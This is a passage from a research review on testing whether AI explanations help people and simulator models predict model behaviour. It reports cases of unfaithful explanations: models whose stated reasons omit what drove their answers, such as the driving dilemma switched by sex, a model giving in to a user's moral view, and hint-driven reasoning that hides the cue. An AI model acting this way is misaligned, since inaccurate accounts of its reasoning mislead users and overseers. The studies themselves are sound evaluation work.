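| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
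| Changing an assumption ("If the Oscars were modified…") | 36% | 40% |
| Adding background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Swapping a key word for a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Strengthening or weakening a word such as "all" | 82% | 84% |

Each row covers 100 questions, so with the explanations, people made about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations consistently help people, but they report no test of whether the human gain could be chance, and confirming a two-point gain takes thousands of paired judgments. The first four rows average 49% without the explanation and 50% with it, about what a coin toss would give. People did better where the alteration was small, and where they could often succeed by repeating GPT-4's first answer. Across the full question set, the model's answer stayed the same for about 65% of the questions with added background facts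 but for only about half of the questions written by language models.

Confidence rose much more than accuracy, but the study can't show what made confidence rise. The volunteers had already seen every question by the second round, and no group received an empty explanation for comparison. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) included that comparison, but used language models in place of human readers. Written explanations of energy forecasts raised the language models' confidence without improving their accuracy, and text with no useful content also raised their confidence.

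GPT-4 was almost three years old when Hong and Roth published, so the result may not hold for newer models, whose explanations may be better or merely more persuasive.

### When an explanation helps and when it distracts

The volunteers also wrote down how they made each prediction. Their comments suggest that an explanation helps when it contains a rule that also applies to the altered question. In one case, GPT-4's explanation included the fact that a US programme provides free or cheap school lunches to eligible students. A volunteer reasoned from this that few students are guaranteed lunch at school, and used that to predict GPT-4's next answer.

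Hase and Bansal give a similar example with highlighted words. Their network rated the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME attributed this to "funny" and "moment". The altered review kept both words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers". Before seeing an explanation, three of six participants correctly predicted that the rating would stay positive. After seeing an explanation from LIME or the similar-example method, five of six did.

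An explanation doesn't help people predict the model's answer to an altered input if it doesn't cover what was changed. One of Hong and Roth's volunteers noted that the explanation for an answer about buying a Boeing 737-800 depended on "if all conditions align". The altered question changed the conditions, and the volunteer couldn't tell whether the answer would change. In Hase and Bansal's study, a rule-based explanation attributed a positive rating to the word "bittersweet". The altered review said "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied, and participants couldn't tell from it what the network would do without the word.

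Explanations can also lead people to change a right prediction to a wrong one. GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. But the comparison was a passing detail that didn't determine GPT-4's next answer. Hong and Roth call such explanations persuasive but not diagnostic. They selected volunteers' comments to illustrate patterns and didn't count how often each pattern occurred, so the comments suggest but can't establish why the average gain was small.

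### Why the model judges gained more than the people

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of test to two language models, and explanations helped the models much more than they helped the volunteers. Explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5, by about 30 percentage points and that of the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, by about 15.

The two sets of figures aren't comparable, because the judges could decline to guess and the people could not. The scoring counted every refusal as an error. For example, when GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations on questions that GPT-4 had written, the results were:

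| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on which it guessed | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy when it guessed | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Overall accuracy | 47.6% | 80.7% |

The explanation led the judge to guess far more often, but its guesses were only slightly more accurate. If it had tossed a coin each time it declined to guess, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points instead of 33.

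On the questions that people also answered, GPT-3.5 gave the same prediction as the volunteers about 60% of the time, both with and without explanations. GPT-4.1's agreement with the volunteers averaged about 57% across the seven kinds of question. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. A judge who is right 85% of the time and a person who is right 63% of the time would agree in about 59% of cases if their errors were independent, so these rates are little evidence that the judges make the same mistakes as people.

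Hong and Roth also report that explanations made the judges less likely to repeat GPT-4's first answer, especially when that answer was wrong, and they treat this as a benefit. But the judges' task is to predict GPT-4, which may well repeat a mistake on a similar question, in which case repeating the wrong answer is the correct prediction.

### Accurate explanations that few people could use

The human studies so far compared methods that differ in many ways, including how accurate and how cluttered their explanations are. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the accuracy of the explanations. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, then showed 200 people jagged line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each chart contained one meaningful peak or valley among many random ones, and its class depended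 on whether the meaningful one was a peak or a valley.

A heat map marked where to look but didn't show the answer, because peaks and valleys got the same colours. The map covered the meaningful bump exactly for one group, and the researchers shifted it for the other groups to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of the bump. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback.

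Average accuracy was 69.0% with the exact map (100% coverage), 62.5% with 85% coverage, 54.4% with 70% and 52.5% with 55%. Guessing would give 50%. The drop from 70% to 55% coverage made no meaningful difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Improving a poor explanation method from 55% to 70% on a scale like this may therefore not help users, though the thresholds could be quite different for real heat maps on real tasks.

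Many people given the exact map still predicted poorly, even though the rule fits in one sentence and they had 20 rounds of practice. Some in that group predicted almost every answer, while others stayed near chance. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their own accuracy only in the group with the exact map, so a developer would need to know already that the explanations were accurate before relying on such ratings.

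Rawshan and colleagues collected 27,600 trials from 340 people, who used either a list of weights or a decision tree to predict the answers of two neural networks. The weights helped most with a network that rated wines, and the tree helped most with one that sorted mushrooms, where the features combined in less regular ways. People were worse at changing one feature of an input to flip the network's answer than at predicting the answer. Loan applicants face the harder of these tasks when they want to know what to change.

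### Whether predicting a model means understanding it

Colin and colleagues argue that people understand a model's rules if they can use them to predict its output correctly. This definition lets an evaluator check understanding instead of relying on an impression of it. Baer and colleagues make a weaker claim, that prediction is one of several abilities that make up understanding.

The weaker claim fits the study's own results better. Some participants predicted the AI well but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. In the group with the exact map, only 14 of 51 people named the peaks and valleys, while 31 named something else, such as the overall trend. Some may have recognised the pattern without being able to put it into words, but people who can't describe the pattern can't tell a developer what to fix.

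People can also predict a model without knowing its rules. Anyone who knows the subject can predict a highly accurate model by giving the correct answer, which is why Hase and Bansal balanced cases the model got right with cases it got wrong. Conversely, people who saw all eight weights of the apartment model had everything they needed to predict it exactly, but did worse than people who saw none.

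How much you can learn from a correct prediction depends on the test inputs. In the bail experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, the sanitised rules left out race but still matched most of the model's decisions, so a law student who had learned them would have predicted the model correctly in most ordinary cases. Changing only the defendant's race in a case would expose the problem, because the decision implied by the rules would stay the same and the model's may change. Chen and colleagues recommend that users and developers choose the altered inputs that matter for their own purposes.

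Predicting a model's answer is also different from noticing that the answer is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included in their experiments an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't, even though the cause was on their screen. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers drew attention away from the odd layout. In the last experiment, they told some participants that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared.

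## Running the prediction test with language models, and training on it

Prediction tests need more judgments than volunteers can easily supply, so researchers often replace the human observer with a simulator, a language model that reads what a person would have read and predicts what the model being tested will answer. A simulator can make hundreds of thousands of predictions, and a developer can repeat the whole test whenever the tested model changes.

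Results from simulators don't carry over directly to people. In Hong and Roth's test of GPT-4's explanations, language models gained far more than the volunteers, who gained two points. At best, a good result with simulators means an explanation contains usable information about the model. Researchers still have to test whether people can use it.

### Normalized simulatability gain

If a simulator is already right 95% of the time without an explanation, even a perfect explanation can add only five points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the room left for improvement:

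normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If a simulator's accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.825 when it reads the explanations, it gains 0.075 out of a possible 0.25. The normalized gain is 0.30, which means the explanations removed a net 30% of the simulator's errors. The same 7.5-point gain starting from 0.50 would give only 0.15. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative score means the simulator did worse with the explanations.

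The division makes the score unstable when the questions are easy. If accuracy without the explanation is 0.98, a one-point change in accuracy with the explanation moves the normalized gain by 0.5, and a one-point change can easily be chance. Reports should give both accuracies alongside the normalized gain.

### Self-explanations from eighteen models

Mayne and colleagues turned records from six public datasets into short descriptions, each with a yes/no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave soon, or whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. A seventh dataset supplied dilemmas about self-driving cars with failed brakes.

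Each description must be paired with a similar question on which to test the predictions. A language model can write this question by altering the original, but the result may describe an impossible person. One earlier method changed a breast cancer patient's age to between 30 and 39 but kept the statement that she had reached menopause at 40 or later. For the six sets of records, Mayne and colleagues instead looked for another real record that differed in no more than two features. They drew 1,000 pairs from each of the seven datasets, or 7,000 in all.

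The experiments, run in January 2026, tested 18 models, from the small Qwen3-0.6B up to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest then available. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five simulators then predicted its answer to the partner question, with and without the explanation.

The explanations improved prediction for all 18 models. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to about 82%, a normalized gain of 35%. The human volunteers' two-point improvement is a normalized gain of about 5%, though they were predicting a different model on different questions. The gain rose steadily with size among the six Qwen models, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

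The result also depends on which simulator makes the predictions.

| Simulator | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

The stronger simulators gained less from the explanations even after normalizing, because they could already predict more without them. A simulator better than Gemini 3 Flash might gain even less, and Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were not the best available. But the five simulators ranked the 18 models in similar orders, so the test is more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how informative any one model's explanations are.

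Some of the improvement came from simulators wrongly predicting a changed answer less often. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, simulators wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. Any text that argued for the original answer might have had a similar effect, whether or not it described the model's reasons.

### Whether a model explains itself better than another model could

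Mayne and colleagues tested this possibility by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, then asking simulators to predict the original model again. They used only the three best models in each family, to avoid swapping in poor explanations.

The models' own explanations gave normalized gains of 30% to 36%, and the swapped ones gave 28% to 33%. Depending on the family, a model's own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which an outside model cannot supply. The advantage is consistent, but the swapped explanations still produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what the simulators learned was what any competent model would have written to support the same answer.

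One case illustrates the remaining tenth. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a junior saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had only just joined, while Sonnet 4.5's emphasized her low pay for her age and education. The partner question described an employee with a higher degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet 4.5 again predicted that she would leave. All five simulators predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

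A model that gives a lot of weight to length of service when it answers will probably also do so when it writes down its reasons. The explanation then helps a user predict the model just as well whether or not the model examined its own reasoning to produce it.

### Explanations that mislead every simulator

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators wrongly predict the model's next answer after reading it. This can happen whether or not the model's original answer was right, so it is a different fault from giving plausible reasons for a wrong answer. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B and between 5.8% and 8.8% for the proprietary models they checked.

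The definition doesn't require that the simulators would have been right without the explanation. If a model behaves so oddly that nobody could have predicted its next answer, its explanation counts as highly misleading even if it didn't change any simulator's prediction. The rates are therefore upper limits on how often explanations actively mislead.

The researchers' main example is a dilemma about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can go straight into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that holding course is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that going straight would kill four women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar principle and made the same switch. Both models' answers fit a rule of sparing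 the women, which neither explanation mentioned.

Each model answered each version only once, so part of the switching could be chance. Mayne and colleagues measured this effect by sampling two models many times. A simulator that always predicted the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalized gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were 36% and 35%, so most of the shortfall has another cause.

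Normalized gain was lowest on the moral dilemmas of the seven datasets, at 6%, compared with 43% on diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a normalized gain of −30% on the dilemmas, which means they made simulators' predictions less accurate. Reporting only the average over all seven datasets would hide this.

The test can also expose a feature that an explanation left out, as in the bail experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000, and gave her job as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman who was otherwise the same. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, but because both changed at once, we can't tell from this pair which one mattered. Over the whole income dataset, highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not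 when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly struggled to describe how they used the relevant features, rather than hiding a social bias.

### Simulators that solve the task themselves

A simulator can also predict a model correctly without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* studies this with classifiers that sort film reviews, news stories, short biographies and emotional comments. The simulator gets examples of a classifier's answers, with or without explanations, and then predicts its answers to new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of those texts, so a simulator that always gave a text's true label would score 50%.

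The researchers first gave the simulator only a description of the task and the names of the classes, and it still scored above 70% on several datasets. Half of the classifier's answers were right, so even a simulator that matched all of those would have to match at least 40% of the wrong ones to reach that score (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). The simulator and the classifier evidently find many of the same texts confusing, so the simulator can predict the classifier well just by doing the same task.

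Adding explanations changed little. Three of the four simulators improved slightly, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, got worse. The content of the explanations also made little difference. For a classifier that told dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another mainly listed words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against "dentist". Simulators scored 0.712 on average with either method.

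An evaluator can stop simulators from solving the task by hiding the class names, so that they have to predict "Class_0" instead of "surgeon". Without examples, a simulator can then only guess. But an explanation can now score well just by revealing the hidden names. The researchers showed this with a deliberately empty explanation that simply named the class the classifier had chosen. It told the simulator that Class_0 meant "surgeon" and nothing else about the classifier, yet it scored higher than every real method. Removing the word "surgeon" would not fix this, because any description of surgery also reveals the name.

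The researchers recommend several precautions:

- Include many cases that the model got wrong, where knowing the right answer doesn't help.
- When class names are hidden, test an explanation that only reveals the names, and don't credit a method that fails to beat it.
- Use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report each one's results separately.
- Repeat the test enough times to tell small gains from noise, and report the size of the gain as well as its statistical significance.
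- Choose new or difficult tasks that simulators can't solve from what they learned in training.

The study supports the last recommendation, because explanations helped most when the classifier had to separate similar emotions such as anger and annoyance. Using several simulators may help less than it seems, since three of the four made the same prediction about 85% of the time. Telling a simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

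The largest simulator had about 15 billion parameters, and none of the simulators reasoned before answering. A stronger one might make better use of an explanation, or might solve the task so well that the explanation matters even less. The researchers also present their account as a hypothesis, since a prediction that stays the same doesn't prove that the simulator ignored the explanation. Mayne and colleagues' test is less exposed to the problem of simulators solving the task themselves, because its questions were hard. On the six datasets with known answers, the models were right between 39% and 68% of the time on average, so a simulator could not predict their answers well just by knowing the correct ones.

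### Highlighted evidence or written reasons

Every kind of explanation can go through the same prediction test, so the test can also compare feature attributions with written rationales. Hong and Roth (2026) made this comparison in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* for three small language models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. For each pair, GPT-5 mini read a model's answer to one question and predicted that model's answer to the other.

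The attributions came from a method that changes parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. Hong and Roth either put them into words with a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", or had a language model rewrite the same evidence more fluently. They compared both versions with the models' own explanations. The table gives the lowest and highest gain across the three models.

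| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence, in a template | 10 to 17 |
| The most influential sentence and its main words, in a template | 8 to 9 |
| A rationale written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten fluently | about 2 |
| The most influential word or phrase, in a template | −1 to 1 |

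Rewriting the explanations fluently removed most of their benefit. Translating technical explanations into plain prose may do the same. Highlighting single words helped very little, probably because a simulator can't tell what a highlighted name or date had to do with the answer.

Roughly three-quarters of the large gain from step-by-step reasoning came from information about the passage, which helps predict the answers of any model that has read it. Reading Llama's reasoning improved the simulator's predictions of Llama's answers by 24 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by about 18 points. In one example, the simulator read in the reasoning that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. When the next question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, the simulator correctly changed its prediction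 from 1890 to "no answer", based more on this fact about the passage than on anything it had learned about the model.

Step-by-step reasoning isn't always more informative. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen models gave users were better for prediction than the models' private reasoning. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, and the models had not written the reasoning to identify the factors that mattered. The two studies' results may differ because of length, the task or how the researchers asked for the explanation.

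Hong and Roth also trained small "student" models to reproduce the larger models' answers, with and without explanations as extra training material. Only step-by-step reasoning helped consistently, although the highlighted sentences had done well with GPT-5 mini. The ranking of methods therefore depends partly on how the evaluator uses the explanations.

### Finding causes by editing the prompt

In all these studies the researchers chose the questions, and the model's behaviour was mostly unremarkable. Developers more often want an explanation when a model has done something strange. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated procedure for such cases, called CHIVE. It has four steps:

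1. Run the model many times on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Have a strong language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have the strong model propose causes, edit the prompt to test each one, and measure how often the behaviour occurs after the edit.
4. Have a judge check how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

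In one investigation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain animation code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly described the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses.

When CHIVE renamed the parameters to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. With the names "upper" and "lower", Gemma was wrong about 57% of the time, and with "range" and "offset" about 20%. Gemma was still wrong 73% of the time when a comment explained what the two parameters did, and removing all the surrounding code made no real difference. Gemma was evidently relying on what the names suggested, even though it had traced the arithmetic correctly.

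CHIVE avoids the main weaknesses of hinted questions because nobody planted the causes and anyone can check the result of each edit. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* all 30 times, with the show's fame as the stated reason. The show was first on the list, and when CHIVE moved it to the end, Qwen picked it only 4 times in 30.

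Karvonen and colleagues don't assume that CHIVE's written explanations are correct, because an investigation may miss a cause. They score predictions only against the measured effects of the edits. A thorough investigation costs about $1.90 in Claude fees, so a developer with access to the model could often investigate directly instead of trusting an explanation.

### Tools that read the model's internals

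Karvonen and colleagues used these results to test three tools for explaining a model from its activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder turns them into a written description. A sparse autoencoder breaks them into separate features, each with a short label.

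A simulator read the conversation and a claim, for example that renaming the parameters would change Gemma's rate of making the mistake by at least 30 points, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it had changed it by no more than 15, and left out cases in between. In some runs, the simulator could also use one of the tools up to five times.

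The table shows the results for Gemma 3 27B. The score is the chance that the simulator rates a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Simulator | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
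| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result when they tested Qwen3-8B, changed the number of consultations, and used another model overnight to try to improve the instructions for using the tools.

The tools' output changed the simulators' predictions, but it made them worse about as often as it made them better. In one conversation, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in its instructions. The natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as thinking about famous streamers, of whom xQc is one, so the simulator wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Without the autoencoder's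 description, the simulator had identified where the name came from.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Of the 479 claims in which an edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only three. A reader who needs to know what would change the model's answer has to guess which of the listed topics mattered.

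The same kinds of tools have helped in audits of models with planted faults, where a hidden topic stands out because nothing in the conversation explains it. In CHIVE's cases, by contrast, the cause is usually visible in the prompt. The tools may also be more useful for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model privately suspected it was being tested. But nobody can check the tools' answers to those questions, so failure on checkable cases is a reason to trust those answers less.

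### Training models to write predictable reasoning

If a simulator can score explanations automatically, a developer can train a model to write explanations that score well. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried this with models of up to 235 billion parameters. As in the hinted-question test, they added a cue, such as a professor's opinion, to a question. A simulator read the model's reasoning for the version with the cue and predicted the model's answer to the version without it.

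If the simulator was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to state openly that the cue had influenced it. It had up to ten attempts to get the simulator to predict correctly. Training then made the successful reasoning more likely and the original less likely. Hase and Potts wanted the reasoning to show whether the model had followed the professor, and were neutral about whether it should.

They scored the result with the geometric mean of two rates, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detects and the share of other answers that it correctly clears:

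score = √(share detected × share cleared)

A simulator that never reports an influence gets 0 on this scale, however rare the influence is, and one that classifies both influenced and uninfluenced answers correctly 90% of the time gets 90. On general-knowledge questions, training raised the score by about 35 points, while describing the test to the model in the prompt raised it by about 11. On problems about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87% of the cue-driven answers after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%.

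One question came from a woman who had eaten her husband's last donut although he had said he was saving it. She added that she thought this was not morally unacceptable. Before training, the model agreed, and its reasoning mentioned her view only in passing. After training, it still agreed, but a reader could see from its reasoning that it was giving in to her. It reasoned that people would usually judge the act unacceptable, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's perspective.

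Training helped much less on ordinary related questions written by a language model, which had no cue to disclose. Simulators predicted the answers only about two points better, and on two of the four datasets that gain came from the answers becoming easier to predict without seeing the reasoning. Training on questions with cues did not help with ordinary questions, or vice versa.

Hase and Potts found a likely reason when they moved the cue from the original question to the partner question. The model then had to describe in advance how it would react to a cue it hadn't seen. It could only guess which cue to discuss, and a comment about answer keys doesn't help when the next question cites a professor. Ordinary questions have the same difficulty, since almost anything about them might change.

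The score also improved little for cues that argued against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. It rose from 53 to 57, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an option. A developer could therefore report a large improvement on the standard hinted-question test even though the model's reasoning about everything else was hardly more informative, much as Zaman and Srivastava had warned.

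### Training models to predict and explain their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on CHIVE's experiments, which cover a much wider range of causes. After a model responded to a prompt, they asked it whether an edit would have changed its behaviour, for example whether renaming the parameters would have changed its description of the range. The model answered yes or no and learned from the measured result. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

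Both models improved on new behaviours and on conversations from a different source. They also improved on hinted questions, which they had never trained on. Before training, Qwen3-8B reported in every case that the user's stated opinion had decided its answer. After training, it reported this in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model never reported the influence before training, and afterwards it did so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, though its estimates separated the two kinds of case better than before.

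On new behaviours, the trained models predicted themselves about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 predicted them from reading the same conversations. This doesn't require self-knowledge, so to test for it, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict both their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so neither had an advantage in predicting its own behaviour.

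Mayne and colleagues had found such an advantage, but it was small and appeared in explanations that models wrote without special training. Karvonen and colleagues' models may still have been learning how the target usually behaves, which an outsider can learn just as well. They might need more data before any benefit from inside information appeared. The two studies also used different tasks, so neither result refutes the other.

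A yes-or-no answer about a given edit is of limited use, because the user has to think of the edit first. The researchers therefore also trained the models to answer an open question about why they had behaved as they did by writing a report that listed the causes and the supporting experiments. They tested the reports by having five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, use them to predict the effects of edits to the prompt.

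Before training, the models' explanations didn't help any of the simulators. This differs from Mayne and colleagues' result, probably because a few facts about a patient are easier to explain than a mistake in a long and messy conversation. After training, the explanations contained specific, confident claims about which edits would matter, but many were wrong. Relying on these claims helped the weakest simulators, whose own predictions were poor, but made the strongest ones worse because it replaced their more accurate predictions.

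Qwen3-8B's answers about hints are an example of this. When asked why it had reached a verdict, the trained model cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had affected the verdict and in 82% of those where it hadn't. It had learned to give the kind of cause that appears in a good report, but not when that cause applied. The larger model distinguished these cases better, citing the opinion in 61% and 31% of them respectively.

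A developer who tested these reports only on a weak simulator would have concluded that the training had worked. The test is harder with a strong simulator, because an explanation has to improve on what the simulator can already work out from the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this harder test may hide real progress, since a report can be largely correct without covering the particular edit. They also tried having a language model judge the reports directly, but found its verdicts unreliable because explanations often named something close to the true cause without quite matching it.

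## Testing whether explanations improve decisions and deserve trust

A nurse who gets a dose recommendation from an AI needs to know whether to accept it, and rarely needs to predict what the AI will suggest next. Prediction tests don't measure how well she makes that decision, and Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that these tests can mislead evaluators about which explanations help people decide. To find out, an evaluator has to give people real cases, let them accept or reject the AI's suggestions, and count how many cases they get right.

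### Counting right and wrong suggestions separately

Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's suggestion when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Two numbers describe it, the share a of right suggestions that the user accepts and the share b of wrong suggestions that the user accepts. Ideal reliance is a = 1 and b = 0. A user who accepts everything has a = b = 1, and a user who ignores the AI has a = b = 0.

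Researchers often combine how often people accept right suggestions and how often they reject wrong ones into one score, the share of all suggestions handled correctly. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and users accept 90% of its right suggestions and 60% of its wrong ones. They handle 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% of suggestions correctly. If explanations raise the two acceptance rates to 95% and 70%, the score rises to 82%, even though users now reject only 30% of the wrong suggestions instead of 40%.

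*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a real case of this. Participants got advice from an AI that used several types of input. Some saw one overall recommendation and others saw a separate one for each type, with or without a written explanation. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for the overall recommendation and 3.8 points for the separate ones. But when the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. That difference could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with effects from a 31% fall in the odds of correcting an error to a 20% rise. The whole gain came from people accepting more of the right advice, and the researchers caution against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

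Acceptance rates also count people who had already reached the AI's answer on their own. In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed measures that avoid this by recording each person's first judgment and using only the cases where either the person or the AI was right, but not both. Suppose a doctor is wrong at first in 40 cases where the AI is right, and switches in 30 of them. She is right at first in 20 cases where the AI is wrong, and keeps her answer in 12. She takes good advice 75% of the time and resists bad advice 60% of the time.

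### When a team can beat its better member

Complementary performance means that a person with AI help does better than either the person or the AI alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) formally defines it as a yes-or-no property that holds when the team's error is smaller than both the person's error and the AI's. A lead of half a point therefore counts as much as a lead of ten, so a report should also give the size of the lead and its margin of error.

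Many studies that credited explanations with better decisions would fail this test. Bansal and colleagues collected several in which people did better with the AI's help, but the AI would have done even better alone.

| Task | People alone | People with AI and explanations | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake reviews | 51.1% right | 74.6% right | 87.0% right |
| Guessing a person's income bracket | 65% right | 73% right | 75% right |
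| Estimating apartment prices | $331,000 average error | $232,000 average error | $200,000 average error |

Jin, Li and Hamarneh give a mathematical reason for such results. Let m be the AI's accuracy and h the user's accuracy when working alone. A user who accepts a suggestion is right whenever the AI is right. A user who rejects it decides alone and is right with probability h. Then:

team accuracy = m × a + h × [m(1 − a) + (1 − m)(1 − b)]

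The first term counts the right suggestions that the user accepts. The square bracket is the share of cases in which the user rejects the suggestion, right or wrong. Wrong suggestions that the user accepts add nothing.

Now suppose explanations look equally convincing for right and wrong answers, and users accept or reject on that basis. Then a = b, the bracket shrinks to 1 − a, and the formula becomes:

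team accuracy = a × m + (1 − a) × h

This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it can't exceed the larger one. The team therefore cannot beat its better member if plausibility is unrelated to correctness, which is the researchers' impossibility theorem. With m = 0.8, h = 0.7 and a = b = 0.9, the team scores 0.72 + 0.07 = 0.79, just below the AI alone. More convincing explanations could raise the score to 0.80 at most, when the user accepts everything and adds nothing.

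The result changes if users accept right suggestions more often than wrong ones. If they accept 95% of right suggestions (a = 0.95) and 50% of wrong ones (b = 0.5), the team scores 0.76 + 0.7 × (0.04 + 0.10) = 0.858, almost six points better than the AI.

Counting cases shows where the six points come from. Over 1,000 cases, the AI alone is right 800 times. The user rejects 100 of its 200 errors and gets 70 of those cases right. She also rejects 40 of its 800 right answers and gets 12 of those wrong. The total is 800 + 70 − 12 = 858. The team therefore beats the AI whenever the errors it repairs outnumber the right answers it spoils:

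h(1 − m)(1 − b) > (1 − h)m(1 − a)

Rearranging this inequality gives the condition in the researchers' second theorem for an AI that is more accurate than its user:

a > [h(1 − m)b + (m − h)] / [m(1 − h)]

The table applies it to the same user and AI.

| Wrong suggestions the user accepts | Right suggestions she must accept to beat the AI |
|---|---|
| 90% | more than 94.2% |
| 50% | more than 70.8% |
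| 10% | more than 47.5% |

If the user is at least as accurate as the AI, she has to beat her own unaided accuracy instead, which requires a > b × h(1 − m) / [m(1 − h)]. When the two are equally accurate, this becomes a > b, so any ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones is enough.

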